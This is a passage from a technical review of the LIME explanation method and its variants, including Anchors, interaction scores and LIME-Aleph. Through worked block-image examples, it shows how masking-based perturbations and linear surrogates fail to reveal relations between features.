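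This is only indirect evidence about unrealistic rows, because the researchers tested each surrogate on perturbations from its own method. A higher R² could mean that CALIME's perturbations are more realistic or just that they are easier to fit. CALIME was also less stable and much slower than LIME. Its score for keeping the same five features after a small input change was 0.435, about half of LIME's, and an explanation took more than 50 seconds, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for LIME.

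### Poor local fit

For the neural networks in these two comparisons, a linear surrogate often fits badly. In both studies, LIME's weights reproduced, on average, about half of the variation in the black box's output. Khadka and colleagues report an average R² of 0.502 for LIME, with values from 0.026 to 0.946. In the experiments of Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, LIME's R² averaged about 0.51 over eight datasets, ranging from 0.243 for images of handwritten digits to 0.886 for a diabetes dataset.

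The forest cover network, which had the least stable list of features, also had the worst fit in the first study, 0.026. This would be expected if instability comes from the mismatch between the surrogate and the black box.

R² can also be low when the surrogate's predictions are nearly right. If the model's output hardly changes across the perturbations, even tiny errors are large relative to that change. The weights would then be close to zero, and ranking them would mean little.

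Poor fit is more serious when it makes LIME rank the wrong features highest. Amoukou and Brunel study a model that switches between two formulas. In one version, the output is 2X₂ if X₆ is zero or less, and 5X₄ if X₆ is positive. For a case with a negative X₆, only X₂ affects the output unless X₆ becomes positive. But some of LIME's perturbations make X₆ positive, and for those the model uses X₄ instead.

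If the columns vary independently and a share p of the total kernel weight falls on the wrong side of the switch, the linear surrogate gives X₂ a weight of 2(1 − p) and X₄ a weight of 5p. With p = 0.3, these are 1.4 and 1.5, so X₄ gets more weight than X₂, even though the model uses X₂ and not X₄ in this case. A narrower kernel would reduce p but also reduce precision, as described above. Amoukou and Brunel prove that SHAP's scores can be wrong in the same way.

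Their own run of LIME on this model is less convincing. They report non-zero weights for X₁ and X₃, whose coefficients they had set to zero in both formulas. With independent columns, such weights should approach zero as the number of perturbations grows, so they are probably sampling noise.

### What the repairs change

Knab and colleagues sort the problems that LIME variants address into five classes:

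- Locality: the perturbations do not represent the model's behaviour near the case.
- Fidelity: the surrogate does not match the black box.
- Interpretability: users cannot easily understand the explanation, or it does not suit the type of data.
- Stability: small changes or repeated runs produce different explanations.
- Efficiency: the explanation takes too long to compute.

Of the 48 LIME variants in one overview, 23 address fidelity and 20 address stability, with some overlap. The evidence for them is uneven, since about half have no public code and many papers compare a new variant only with the original LIME.

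Most of the variants improve the estimate but still give the explanation as a list of features with weights. The table shows this for several of them.

| Variant | Main problem | What it changes | Form of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayLIME | Repeated runs differ | Adds prior knowledge to the regression | Weights |
| S-LIME | Repeated runs differ | Adjusts the number of perturbations | Weights |
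| GLIME | Repeated runs differ | Draws more perturbations near the case | Weights |
| OptiLIME | Choice of kernel width | Searches for a suitable width | Weights |
| Green LIME | Too many queries | Places perturbations by design | Weights |
| CALIME | Unrealistic perturbations | Respects causal links between columns | Weights |
| ABLE | Poor local fit | Samples both sides of the decision boundary | Weights |
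| NDT-LIME | Poor local fit | Replaces the linear surrogate with a tree | Rules or weights |

BayLIME uses Bayesian regression, which combines the black box's outputs with an initial estimate of the weights. The initial estimate keeps the result stable when there are few perturbations, but Bouyahia and Kalogeratos point out that a wrong estimate can also bias the result. S-LIME calculates how many perturbations a stable explanation needs, and so uses more queries.

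GLIME builds the kernel into the sampling by drawing fewer distant perturbations instead of giving them little weight. This makes better use of each query but in principle leads to the same best-fitting line. The measurements by Khadka and colleagues are consistent with this. GLIME kept the same top five features slightly more often than LIME, scoring 0.903 against 0.878, and the average R² was 0.502 for both.

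Green LIME, by Stadler and colleagues, chooses its perturbations using D-optimal design, a method from the statistics of experiments. This method looks for the set of points that makes the combined uncertainty of the weights as small as possible. With one feature, the best design has just two points, one on each side of the case. Querying the same point again would add no information, because the black box would return the same number. Green LIME therefore adds a little random noise to the chosen points to make as many perturbations as the user wants.

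The design depends on the kernel width, and Stadler and colleagues assume that the user has a good one. In their own tests, they take the width from OptiLIME, which runs LIME many times with different widths. They concede that this makes no sense when queries are expensive, which is the situation Green LIME is meant for.

ABLE, Khadka and colleagues' method, looks for the decision boundary, where the model switches from one class to another. It starts from points near the case and changes each one slightly until the predicted class flips, then changes the new point until the class flips back. A linear classifier fitted to these pairs closely approximates the boundary. The best version reached an average R² of 0.906, compared with LIME's 0.502, but ABLE's test points all lay within a small radius of the case, where almost any smooth function is close to linear. Three of the four versions need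 the network's gradients, so they are not model-agnostic. The fourth only queries the model and reached 0.831.

NDT-LIME, from Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, replaces LIME's linear surrogate with a small neural network built from a decision tree. It fits the tree to the weighted perturbations, then converts it into a network with one unit for each split and one for each leaf. It also makes the yes-or-no decision at each split gradual, so that training can adjust all the splits together. The average R² over the eight datasets rises from about 0.51 with a linear surrogate to about 0.75. The largest gain is on house prices in California, from 0.297 to 0.960. On house prices in Ames, Iowa, R² falls from 0.865 to 0.713, perhaps because a straight line already fits that model well and a tree needs many steps to imitate one. The explanations also vary more between runs, with cosine similarity on the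 handwritten digits dropping from 0.980 to 0.816.

A user of NDT-LIME can read a path through the tree as a rule, such as "income is high and the house is new". Such a rule can show that two features matter together, which separate weights cannot do. But with gradual splits, every leaf contributes something to the output, so a single path describes the surrogate only approximately. The R² figures are for the whole network, so they do not measure how well a rule taken from it would match the black box.

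Knab and colleagues count 12 of the 48 variants as changing how the explanation is presented. Some of these add a dashboard or let the user listen to parts of a recording, but others change what the explanation can express. Anchors, a later method from LIME's developers, produces rules, for example that "not bad" indicates positive sentiment. That rule states the combination of words that was missing from LIME's explanation of "This is not bad." Another variant, gLIME, draws a graph of the statistical links between features.

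These rules and graphs still refer only to the features of one input. For the suspect review r1, Anchors could identify two words that matter together, but its rule could not include r2, the other review by the same author, unless someone had added a feature about r2 to the description of r1. LIME-Aleph, which Knab and colleagues list under interpretability, replaces the linear surrogate with an inductive logic programming system, so its rules can contain relations such as left_of.

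## Why switching parts off cannot reveal a relation

Like the original method, most LIME variants perturb the input by removing parts of it and fit a surrogate with one term for each part. Both choices lose information about relations between the parts, but at different steps, so fixing one does not necessarily fix the other. The perturbations matter more, because no later step can recover the information they leave out.

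### Two classifiers with identical answers

One of the artificial block images has a green block in column 3 and a blue block in column 6 of the eight-by-eight grid. Classifier 1 returns 1 if an image contains a green block and a blue block, and 0 otherwise. Classifier 2 returns 1 only if a green block is to the left of a blue one. Both return 1 for this image. For its mirror image, where blue is on the left, classifier 1 still returns 1 but classifier 2 returns 0. This comparison is a thought experiment, not a published result, but readers can check every step by hand.

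LIME divides the image into 64 patches and masks some of them with the red of the background. Let z_green be 1 if the patch with the green block is visible and 0 if it is masked, and define z_blue in the same way. Assume that a masked block counts as absent. Classifier 1 then returns 1 only if both blocks are visible, so its output is

z_green × z_blue

If both blocks are visible, they are still in columns 3 and 6, so classifier 2 returns 1 as well. If either is masked, no green block is to the left of a blue one, so classifier 2 returns 0. Its output is therefore also z_green × z_blue. The other 62 patches are red whether or not LIME masks them, so masking them changes neither classifier's output. The two classifiers therefore return the same output for all 2⁶⁴ possible perturbations.

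The classifiers would give different answers for the mirror image, but LIME never produces that image because masking doesn't move blocks. More perturbations, a different kernel or a better surrogate would not help, because an explainer that receives the same codes and the same answers must produce the same explanation, apart from random variation between runs.

This applies well beyond LIME. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, describe removal with a "subset function", which gives the model's output for each set of features that remain. Each method summarises this function differently. With red masks, classifiers 1 and 2 have the same subset function, so any method that summarises it gives them the same scores. For both classifiers, each block scores 1 under occlusion, which removes one patch at a time, and 0.5 under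 the Shapley value.

*Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts* notes that highlighting two parts of an image could mean that both parts matter or that a specific relation between them does. With masking, a similar ambiguity arises before anything is displayed, because the data that the explainer collects do not distinguish the two cases.

### When masking does give something away

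A real network may not treat a masked block as absent. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, point out that an important patch can get a weight near zero if the fill resembles it. A grey fill has the opposite problem, since a network that has never encountered grey squares may react to them unpredictably. Two networks that have learned the rules of classifiers 1 and 2 could then give different answers to the same perturbation. Their explanations would differ because of how each network handles grey squares, not because of the relation "left of".

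The argument also assumes that the fill adds no new blocks. Some removal-based methods, including SHAP, replace absent features with values from other cases. Suppose an explainer keeps the green patch in column 3 and fills the rest of the picture from an image whose only block is a blue one in column 1. Classifier 1 now returns 1, and classifier 2 returns 0. With such fills, the scores for the two classifiers can differ, but the explanation is still a list of patches with one number per patch.

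Deleting words from a text has a similar effect to masking. Suppose one classifier requires "not" and "bad" to be present, and another also requires "not" to come before "bad". The two classifiers give the same answer as each other on every perturbation of "This is not bad.", because deletion keeps the remaining words in order. But deletion can change which words are next to each other. A classifier that requires "not" directly before "bad" rejects "not very bad" and accepts "not bad", so LIME can report "very" as evidence against the class. Removing a word can therefore reveal a relation if it changes that relation. If LIME replaces "very" with a placeholder instead, this clue is lost because "not" and "bad" are still separated.

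### What the linear surrogate loses

The second loss occurs in the fit, and it affects even rules that give different outputs on the perturbed inputs. Let classifier 3 return 1 if both blocks are present or both are absent, and 0 otherwise. It differs from classifier 1, a logical AND, only when both blocks are masked, in which case classifier 1 returns 0 and classifier 3 returns 1.

When the fit gives the four patterns equal weight, a block's coefficient is the average output when the block is visible minus the average when it is masked. For AND, these averages are 0.5 and 0, so each block gets 0.5. For matching, both averages are 0.5, so each block gets 0. LIME would list neither block, although the output depends only on these two.

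Now suppose that the kernel favours perturbations close to the original, with a weight of 1 if both blocks are visible, 0.5 if only one is visible and 0.1 if neither is. Both rules treat the blocks alike, so the surrogate has the form

g = φ₀ + φ(z_green + z_blue)

Let e₂, e₁ and e₀ be the surrogate's errors (output minus prediction) with two, one and no blocks visible. The two one-block patterns have a combined weight of 1. At the best fit, the weighted errors must add up to zero, and so must the weighted errors multiplied by the number of visible blocks:

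e₂ + e₁ + 0.1e₀ = 0

2e₂ + e₁ = 0

These equations give e₁ = −2e₂ and e₀ = 10e₂. For AND, the errors are e₂ = 1 − φ₀ − 2φ, e₁ = −φ₀ − φ and e₀ = −φ₀, so e₂ = 1/15, φ = 0.8 and φ₀ = −0.67. For matching, e₀ is 1 − φ₀ instead, so e₂ = 2/15, φ = 0.6 and φ₀ = −0.33.

| Visible blocks | Kernel weight | AND: output | AND: surrogate | Matching: output | Matching: surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.87 |
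| Green only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Blue only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0 | −0.67 | 1 | −0.33 |

LIME would highlight the green and blue blocks for both rules, so the user would see the same picture. The weights behind the picture are 0.8 and 0.6, but the user could not tell from 0.6 that removing both blocks would restore the original output.

The two explanations do differ in fit error. The weighted squared error is 0.07 for AND (R² = 0.87) and 0.27 for matching (R² = 0.49). A careful user would trust the matching explanation less, but an R² near 0.5 is ordinary for LIME on neural networks, and it doesn't indicate which rule the surrogate has missed.

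A more local kernel makes these two rules harder to distinguish. They differ only on the picture without blocks, which is the perturbation furthest from the original. As its weight approaches zero, the coefficients of both rules approach 1. A wide kernel separates the rules, but it brings the blocks' coefficients for matching close to zero. The package's default behaves much like a wide kernel. About half of the 64 patches are usually off, so masking one or two more hardly changes the kernel weight. The coefficients would be roughly 0.51 for AND and 0.03 for matching.

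Garreau and Mardaoui derived a general result for rules like AND. Their simplest black box is a shape detector, which returns 1 if every pixel in a fixed set is brighter than a threshold. Suppose the shape is spread over p patches, each of which becomes too dark when masked. With a wide kernel, a patch's weight is twice the difference between the average output when the patch is visible and the average over all perturbations. The whole shape is visible in one of every 2ᵖ perturbations, and in one of every 2ᵖ⁻¹ of those that keep a given patch. The weight is therefore

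2(1/2ᵖ⁻¹ − 1/2ᵖ) = 1/2ᵖ⁻¹

This gives 0.5 for two patches, as in the example above, and about 0.06 for five. The formula closely matched LIME's actual weights in a test on an image of a handwritten digit, with 1,000 perturbations and five repetitions. Garreau and Mardaoui find this reassuring because LIME gives positive weight to the patches that contain the shape. But they note that the result depends only on which patches the shape touches. A diagonal line and a curve that cross the same patches would get the same explanation.

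*LIMEtree* (2020), which replaces the linear surrogate with a tree, attributes such failures to the combination of the interpretable representation and the linear model, and describes a fix as impractical unless one of the two changes. For AND and matching, changing the surrogate is enough. A small decision tree that splits on the green block and then on the blue one can reproduce each rule exactly, with a different tree for each. A tree also fits classifiers 1 and 2 exactly, but it is the same tree for both.

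### Interaction scores

Another way to go beyond separate weights is to score pairs of features. The basic calculation, which *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) describes as a signed sum over four patterns of inclusion, is

I = f(both) − f(green only) − f(blue only) + f(neither)

This score is 0 if the effects of the two blocks add up. For AND, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and for matching it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. If classifier 4 returns 1 when at least one block is present, its score is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The three rules have different scores, even though classifiers 1 and 4 both had weights of 0.5 in the equally weighted fit.

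With more than two features, the result also depends on which others are present, so Shapley interaction indices average it over subsets of the remaining features. *InstaSHAP* (2025) traces these indices to a 1999 index whose scores did not have to add up to the model's prediction. In 2019, the Shapley-Taylor index restored the requirement that they do. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends scoring groups of features when joint effects are central, as in drug combinations and protein interactions.

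Interaction scores can also come from a surrogate. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes one index, Faithful Shapley, as the best weighted least-squares fit with terms for groups up to a chosen size. For the two blocks, such a surrogate has an extra term for the product z_green × z_blue. It then has four coefficients for four patterns and can fit any rule exactly. AND becomes z_green × z_blue, and matching becomes

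1 − z_green − z_blue + 2(z_green × z_blue)

The product term fixes the second loss but makes the explanation longer. An image with 64 patches has 2,016 pairs and 41,664 groups of three. The term does not fix the first loss. Classifiers 1 and 2 both equal z_green × z_blue on every perturbation, so both have an interaction score of 1. The score shows that the two blocks matter jointly, but it is equally consistent with "both are present" and "one is left of the other".

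A single score can be ambiguous even without spatial relations. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) compares an OR rule when both inputs are on with an AND rule when only one is. Under OR, each input makes the other unnecessary, while under AND, the missing input prevents the other from having any effect. If the explainer replaces inputs with values from background cases in which each is on half the time, the interaction score is −0.25 for both rules (1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 for OR and 0 − 0 − 0.5 + 0.25 for AND).

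As a remedy, Oh compares a feature's effect on its own with its effect alongside the other features, and adds one of six labels, such as "amplified", "redundant" or "gated" (switched off by another feature). On functions with known rules, the labels correctly identified substitution and gating in about three quarters of cases, while interaction scores alone never could. On real tables, 45% to 57% of feature pairs with almost identical SHAP values had different labels. The labels add information that a single score per feature omits. They describe how a feature's effect depends on the rest of the input, but not how the features are related. In the block image, with a plain red picture as the background case, the green block has no effect alone and an effect of 1 beside the blue block, so its label is "amplified" for both classifier 1 and classifier 2.

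### Anchors

Anchors gives up weights in favour of rules. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define an anchor as a set of conditions that are true of the input and that nearly always preserve the prediction, whatever happens to the rest. If A is the set of conditions and D(z|A) is the distribution of perturbations that satisfy them, A must meet the requirement

precision(A) = probability that f(z) = f(x), for z drawn from D(z|A), ≥ τ

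The precision threshold τ is set to 0.95. The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping several candidates and using its queries where the best candidate is still uncertain. Of the rules that meet the threshold, it returns the one with the largest coverage, the share of all perturbations that satisfy the rule. Because the method estimates precision from samples, its guarantee is probabilistic. *MAnchors* (2025) states that the returned rule must reach the threshold with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number chosen in advance.

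For text, the conditions are usually that certain words are present. In an example from *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), four words of a restaurant review together keep the prediction positive with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a reader who sees a positive LIME weight on "not" in one sentence may expect "not" to be positive elsewhere, which would be wrong for "not good". The anchor {"not", "bad"} is less likely to mislead the reader in this way because it applies only when both words are present.

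In one task of a user study, 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course tried to predict how a system would answer questions about a picture. When they were confident enough to make a prediction, they were right 61.5% of the time without an explanation, 57.5% after one LIME explanation and 93.0% after one anchor. They were more cautious with anchors, though, and made a prediction for only 31.9% of the questions, compared with 71.5% for LIME.

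Suppose Anchors masks each patch of the block image that the rule does not require with probability one half. If the rule requires only the green block, blue is visible half the time and the precision is 0.5 for both classifier 1 and classifier 2. If the rule requires both blocks, the precision is 1. The anchor is "the green patch and the blue patch are present" for both classifiers, and also for classifier 3, since an anchor does not describe what happens when its conditions fail.

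| Classifier | Returns 1 if | LIME weight of each block | Interaction score | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both blocks are present | 0.5 | 1 | Green and blue |
| 2 | Green is left of blue | 0.5 | 1 | Green and blue |
| 3 | Both or neither are present | 0 | 2 | Green and blue |
| 4 | At least one is present | 0.5 | −1 | Green or blue alone |

The LIME column assumes equal kernel weights. Every entry in the first two rows is the same.

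The published image version of Anchors keeps the patches in the rule and, rather than masking the others, covers them with another image, which can bring in new objects. Suppose half of the overlaid images contain one blue block in a random position and none contain a green block. With only the original green patch fixed in column 3, classifier 1 returns 1 about 49% of the time and classifier 2 about 31%, because classifier 2 needs the new blue block to be in columns 4 to 8. These perturbations do separate the classifiers, but the language of the rule cannot express the difference. Both figures are below the threshold and fixing both patches gives a precision of 1, so the anchor is again the same.

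Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that all perturbation-based methods need a distribution of perturbations "expressive enough to reveal the model's behavior". They describe their overlaid images as quite unrealistic and leave better distributions to future work.

### Relations as features

LIME's general formula doesn't require the entries of x′ to stand for words or patches. An entry only has to be 1 or 0, so it could record whether left_of(green, blue) is true. The Anchors paper does something similar when it explains how a program assigns parts of speech, by including the tags of neighbouring words in the interpretable representation. One resulting rule is that "play" is a noun if the previous word is a determiner, such as "a". This rule depends on a relation between two words, but an ordinary feature can represent it because the other word's position is fixed.

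A more general method comes from Srinivasan, Baskar and colleagues (2022), in *Composition of Relational Features with an Application to Explaining Black-Box Predictors*. They define a relational feature by a first-order rule and a set of background facts. The feature is 1 for an object if the rule and the facts together imply that the object has the property, and 0 otherwise. Their example uses toy trains with cars of different kinds:

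p(X) ← has_car(X, Y), short(Y), closed(Y)

p(X) ← has_car(X, Y), has_car(X, Z), short(Y), closed(Z)

The first feature is 1 if the train has a car that is both short and closed. The second is 1 if it has a short car and a closed car, whether or not they are the same car. Both features are 1 for train t1. For train t2, the first is 0 and the second is 1, because its short car is open and its closed car is long. The features "has a short car" and "has a closed car" are 1 for both trains, so they cannot distinguish t1 from t2.

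This recoding greatly increases the number of entries. An image with ten objects needs only ten entries for presence, but ten objects form 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs, so three two-place relations require 270 entries, one for each ground atom. A single three-place relation, such as "A is between B and C", adds another 720. Rules with variables multiply the possibilities further. Srinivasan and colleagues keep the number manageable by declaring in advance which predicates a rule may use and what types of object they apply to. In their experiments with artificial data, they also limited the starting rules to two conditions and discarded those that applied to fewer than ten examples. With any such limit, the explainer can miss a relation because it was left off the list.

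The entries also depend on one another, whereas LIME can mask any combination of patches. Suppose three blocks stand in different columns. The relation left_of has six atoms for them, which gives 2⁶ = 64 codes, but the blocks can be arranged from left to right in only six ways. If A is left of B and B is left of C, then A must be left of C. With ten blocks, there are about 10²⁷ codes for left_of but only 3,628,800 possible orders. Switching these entries on and off at random would almost never produce a code that any picture could match.

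For the same reason, an explainer often cannot change one relation and leave the others alone. If it moves the green block from the left of the blue block to the right, the green block may also pass a cyan one. The change in output could then come from either relation, and only further pictures could show which. Some entries, such as left_of(green, blue) and right_of(blue, green), always have the same value, so no experiment can separate their effects. Ridge regression would give each half the weight, while Lasso might keep one and drop the other.

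A relational feature can mislead if the perturbations still only mask parts of the image. This table adds an entry for left_of(green, blue) to the two entries for presence. The new entry is 1 only when both blocks are visible in that order. The first four rows show every combination that masking can produce, and the last adds a picture with the blue block on the left.

| Picture | Green | Blue | left_of | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
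|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue masked | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Green masked | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both masked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue on the left | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the first four rows, the left_of column matches the output of both classifiers. A linear surrogate therefore gives left_of a weight of 1 and both blocks a weight of 0, with an R² of 1. This explanation is correct for classifier 2 but false for classifier 1, which doesn't use position at all. The perfect fit would give the user no reason to doubt the false explanation.

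The fifth picture corrects this. With equal weights on the five rows, classifier 2 still has weights of 0, 0 and 1 for green, blue and left_of, while classifier 1 now has 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The 0.25 is an error of the linear surrogate, which has no term for the two blocks together. If the surrogate also includes the product of the two presence entries, it gives that product a weight of 1 and left_of a weight of 0 for classifier 1, and the reverse for classifier 2.

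An explainer can obtain such pictures by swapping blocks, or it can use existing data instead of artificial inputs. Srinivasan and colleagues chose the second approach for a graph neural network that predicts whether chemical compounds inhibit the growth of cancer cells. They trained a second model, built from relational features, to reproduce the network's predictions on the training data. Every combination of features in that data belongs to a real molecule. The system offers an explanation only if the second model's prediction for the compound matches the network's. But the second model approximates the network across the whole dataset, so it lacks LIME's focus on the neighbourhood of one input. Existing data may also contain few examples that distinguish two closely related rules.

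With suitable features and perturbations, even LIME's plain linear surrogate can express a relation. Suppose an explainer redraws the green and blue blocks in columns chosen independently at random from 1 to 8, keeps them in different rows, and describes each picture by the two column numbers. With equal weights, the best linear fit for classifier 2 is

g = 0.4375 + 0.125 × (blue column − green column)

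The linear model's R² is 0.67. Its output rises as blue moves right, falls as green moves right, and depends only on the distance between them. This is a fair linear approximation of "green is left of blue". For classifier 1, the output is always 1 and both columns have a weight of 0. The blocks have to move far enough to change sides. If each moved by at most one column, green would stay to the left of blue in every picture, and the two classifiers would again be indistinguishable.

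The limit therefore comes from LIME's usual representation and perturbations, not from its use of a local surrogate. An image classifier at least accepts a redrawn picture as input, but the link between the suspect review r1 and its author's other review is outside r1.

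## Swapping objects and learning logic rules

LIME-Aleph produces such redrawn pictures by swapping two patches of an image. It keeps LIME's search for important patches but replaces the linear surrogate with Aleph, an inductive logic programming (ILP) system. Aleph learns first-order rules from positive and negative examples and a set of background facts.

Rabold, Siebers and Schmid first combined LIME with Aleph in *Explaining Black-Box Classifiers with ILP* (2018). People had to define the visual concepts for this system in advance. *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts*, the 2019 paper that introduced the block images, describes a version that extracts colours and spatial relations automatically.

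### From patches to examples

The 2019 method needs an image, a black box, a number k and a threshold θ. It works as follows:

1. It divides the image into a regular grid of patches, runs LIME and keeps the k patches with the highest weights.
2. It computes each patch's average colour and records the nearest colour name as a fact, such as has_color(p1, green).
3. It compares the patches' positions and records every relation that holds between two of them. The choices are left_of, right_of, top_of and bottom_of, plus on and under for patches that touch vertically.
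4. For each recorded relation, it swaps the two patches in the original image and works out all the relations again.
5. It queries the black box with the new picture. A score of at least θ makes the picture a positive example, and a lower score makes it a negative one. The original image is always a positive example.
6. Aleph learns a rule that separates the positive from the negative examples.

Swapping the green and blue blocks changes the answer of classifier 2 (green left of blue) but not that of classifier 1 (both present), so LIME-Aleph can distinguish the two classifiers, which masking could not do. No swap produces a negative example for classifier 1, so Aleph's rule needs no conditions. The user learns that the order of the blocks doesn't matter, but not that both must be present, because the method never removes a block after the first step.

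### How Aleph searches for a rule

*Enriching LIME with Inductive Logic Programming* (Rabold, 2023), a master's thesis completed in 2018, illustrates Aleph's task with a family. The background facts are that Rob and Susan are parents of Peter, that Peter is a parent of Emily and Bert, and that Rob, Peter and Bert are male. The positive examples are that Rob is the grandfather of Emily and of Bert. The negative examples pair Rob with Peter, Susan with Emily, and Bert with himself.

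Aleph starts by choosing one positive example, say grandfather(rob, emily). It then collects the facts it can connect to that example and replaces the names with variables. The user controls this step with mode declarations, which state what predicates a rule may contain and how their variables may link up. Rabold's declarations allow a parent condition only if the child already appears in the rule, so Aleph gets from Emily to Peter and from Peter to Rob and Susan. The result is the most specific rule for this example, known as the bottom clause:

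grandfather(X, Y) ← parent(Z, Y), parent(X, Z), parent(S, Z), male(X), male(Z)

This rule is too narrow because it excludes every grandfather whose grandchild descends from his daughter. Aleph therefore searches for a shorter rule that uses only some of these conditions. By default, it scores each candidate by P − N, where P is the number of positive examples the rule covers and N is the number of negative examples it covers.

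| Conditions in the rule | P | N | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| male(X) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| parent(Z, Y), parent(X, Z) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| parent(Z, Y), parent(X, Z), male(X) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The third rule still covers Susan, who is Emily's grandmother, and adding male(X) excludes her. Aleph adds the fourth rule to its results, removes the positive examples that the rule covers, and starts again with any that remain. Here none remain, so it stops.

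In LIME-Aleph, each picture is one example, and the colours and relations of its patches are the background facts. The 2018 version replaced LIME's kernel with a weight for each example, which Rabold gives as 1/(1 + d)², where d is the example's distance from the original image. Mistakes on images similar to the original therefore counted more. The algorithm in the 2019 paper has no such weights.

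### The blocks experiments

For the first 2019 experiment, the researchers trained a small neural network to recognise images with a green block left of a blue one. They left out pooling layers, which merge neighbouring values and so lose information about position. The network classified 93.47% of the validation images correctly.

They then explained one positive image, which the network had scored 0.898. They set k to 3 because they knew the image contained two blocks and wanted one patch of background as well. They set θ to 0.8. LIME-Aleph produced three positive and four negative examples. Aleph found a single rule that classified all seven correctly: an image belongs to the class if it contains a green block left of a blue block. For a second image, it found a rule with a different structure but the same meaning.

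The second experiment used a more complex concept, in which a tower has a blue block at the bottom and a cyan and a green block above it in either order, each directly on top of the one below. The network reached a validation accuracy of 98.70%. With k = 3 and θ = 0.8, LIME-Aleph produced five positive and six negative examples and learned a rule that only required the cyan block to be on top of some other block. This rule classified nine of the eleven examples correctly (81.82%). With k = 4, which added a patch of background, the rule required cyan to be above blue. Both rules are true of every tower but also of many pictures that are not towers, and the paper concedes that they are too general.

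### Eleven examples, four pictures

These counts make the evidence look larger than it is. LIME-Aleph makes one new picture for each relation, but all relations between the same two patches lead to the same swap. Three patches form three pairs, so there can be at most four different pictures, including the original.

The published tower results fit this exactly if the original tower had a blue block at the bottom, a cyan one in the middle and a green one on top. That tower has ten relations, three each for top_of and bottom_of and two each for on and under. Together with the original, they give eleven examples.

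| Order from bottom to top | Blocks swapped | Examples | Tower | Cyan on another block | Cyan above blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, cyan, green | None | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blue, green, cyan | Cyan and green | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyan, blue, green | Blue and cyan | 4 | No | No | No |
| Green, cyan, blue | Blue and green | 2 | No | Yes | No |

This reconstruction gives five positive and six negative examples, as in the paper. The rule "cyan on another block" misclassifies only the last picture, which counts twice, so its accuracy is 9/11. "Cyan above blue" classifies all eleven examples correctly, so Aleph did not find the better rule when k was 3.

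Even the better rule does not fully define a tower. With green at the bottom, blue in the middle and cyan on top, cyan is above blue but the picture isn't a tower. This picture is two swaps from the original, and LIME-Aleph only ever makes one. Swaps among three stacked blocks also never leave a gap, so they cannot show whether the blocks have to touch.

The successful first experiment has a similar weakness. Its seven examples fit a picture in which each pair of patches has one relation and its inverse, as happens when all three patches are in the same row. For example, the green block could be in column 3, the blue block in column 6 and the background patch in column 8.

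| Patches swapped | Green's column | Blue's column | Examples | Green left of blue | Green in the left half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Green and blue | 6 | 3 | 2 | No | No |
| Green and background | 8 | 6 | 2 | No | No |
| Blue and background | 3 | 8 | 2 | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns are identical. A classifier that required a blue block anywhere and a green block in the left half of the picture would produce the same three positive and four negative examples. In the experiments, LIME-Aleph recorded only the colour of each patch and its relations to other patches, so it would also have explained this classifier with "green is left of blue". According to the 2019 paper, the method can also extract a patch's general location, but both rules would then fit all seven examples equally well. The rule was probably right in the experiment, because the researchers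 had trained the network on that concept, but the swaps alone could not have established this. Moving both blocks two columns to the right would distinguish the two classifiers, since green would still be left of blue but no longer in the left half.

A swap can also change several relations at once, such as both the vertical and the horizontal order of two blocks. Only swaps with a third patch can then show which relation matters. In the first experiment, the third patch was a piece of plain background. Background patches all have LIME weights near zero, so it is largely a matter of chance which one LIME-Aleph selects and whether it helps.

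### Choices that limit the rule

LIME-Aleph can find only relations from a list that someone has written in advance. In the experiments, the list contained six spatial relations. If a network had required two blocks to be exactly three columns apart, no rule built from those relations could have expressed that requirement.

The first step can also discard an object that belongs in the rule. LIME-Aleph keeps the patches with the highest weights, and as the previous section showed, a linear surrogate can give a weight near zero to a block that matters only in combination with another. A block that counts against the class gets a negative weight, so LIME-Aleph is even less likely to select it. The 2019 paper advises choosing k too large rather than too small when the number of relevant objects is unknown. But ten patches form 45 pairs, so a large k means more queries and more relations for Aleph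 to search.

On photographs, the patches that LIME selects depend on how the software divides the image. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) compared four ways of dividing biological images and found that the selected patches varied strongly with the method. The patches selected with Quick-Shift, the usual method for LIME, agreed least with the areas a person had marked as relevant, and those selected with Compact-Watershed agreed most.

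Swapping is also difficult in photographs because, unlike the squares of a grid, the regions have irregular shapes. A patch containing an eye, for example, does not fit into the outline of a nose. The 2019 paper suggests placing a standard shape, such as a square or a circle, over each important region so that the regions can trade places. The regions would then fit, but the resulting collages might look unlike anything in the network's training data.

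Rabold's thesis did apply LIME and Aleph to photographs, by masking patches at random instead of swapping them. The black box was Google's Inception network. People could add labels and relations to the patches by hand. For a goldfish, Aleph learned eight rules from 200 copies of the photograph. One rule, which required the patch with the eye to be visible, covered 105 of the 182 copies that still counted as a goldfish. None of the eight rules contained a relation, while one of the nine rules for a school bus did.

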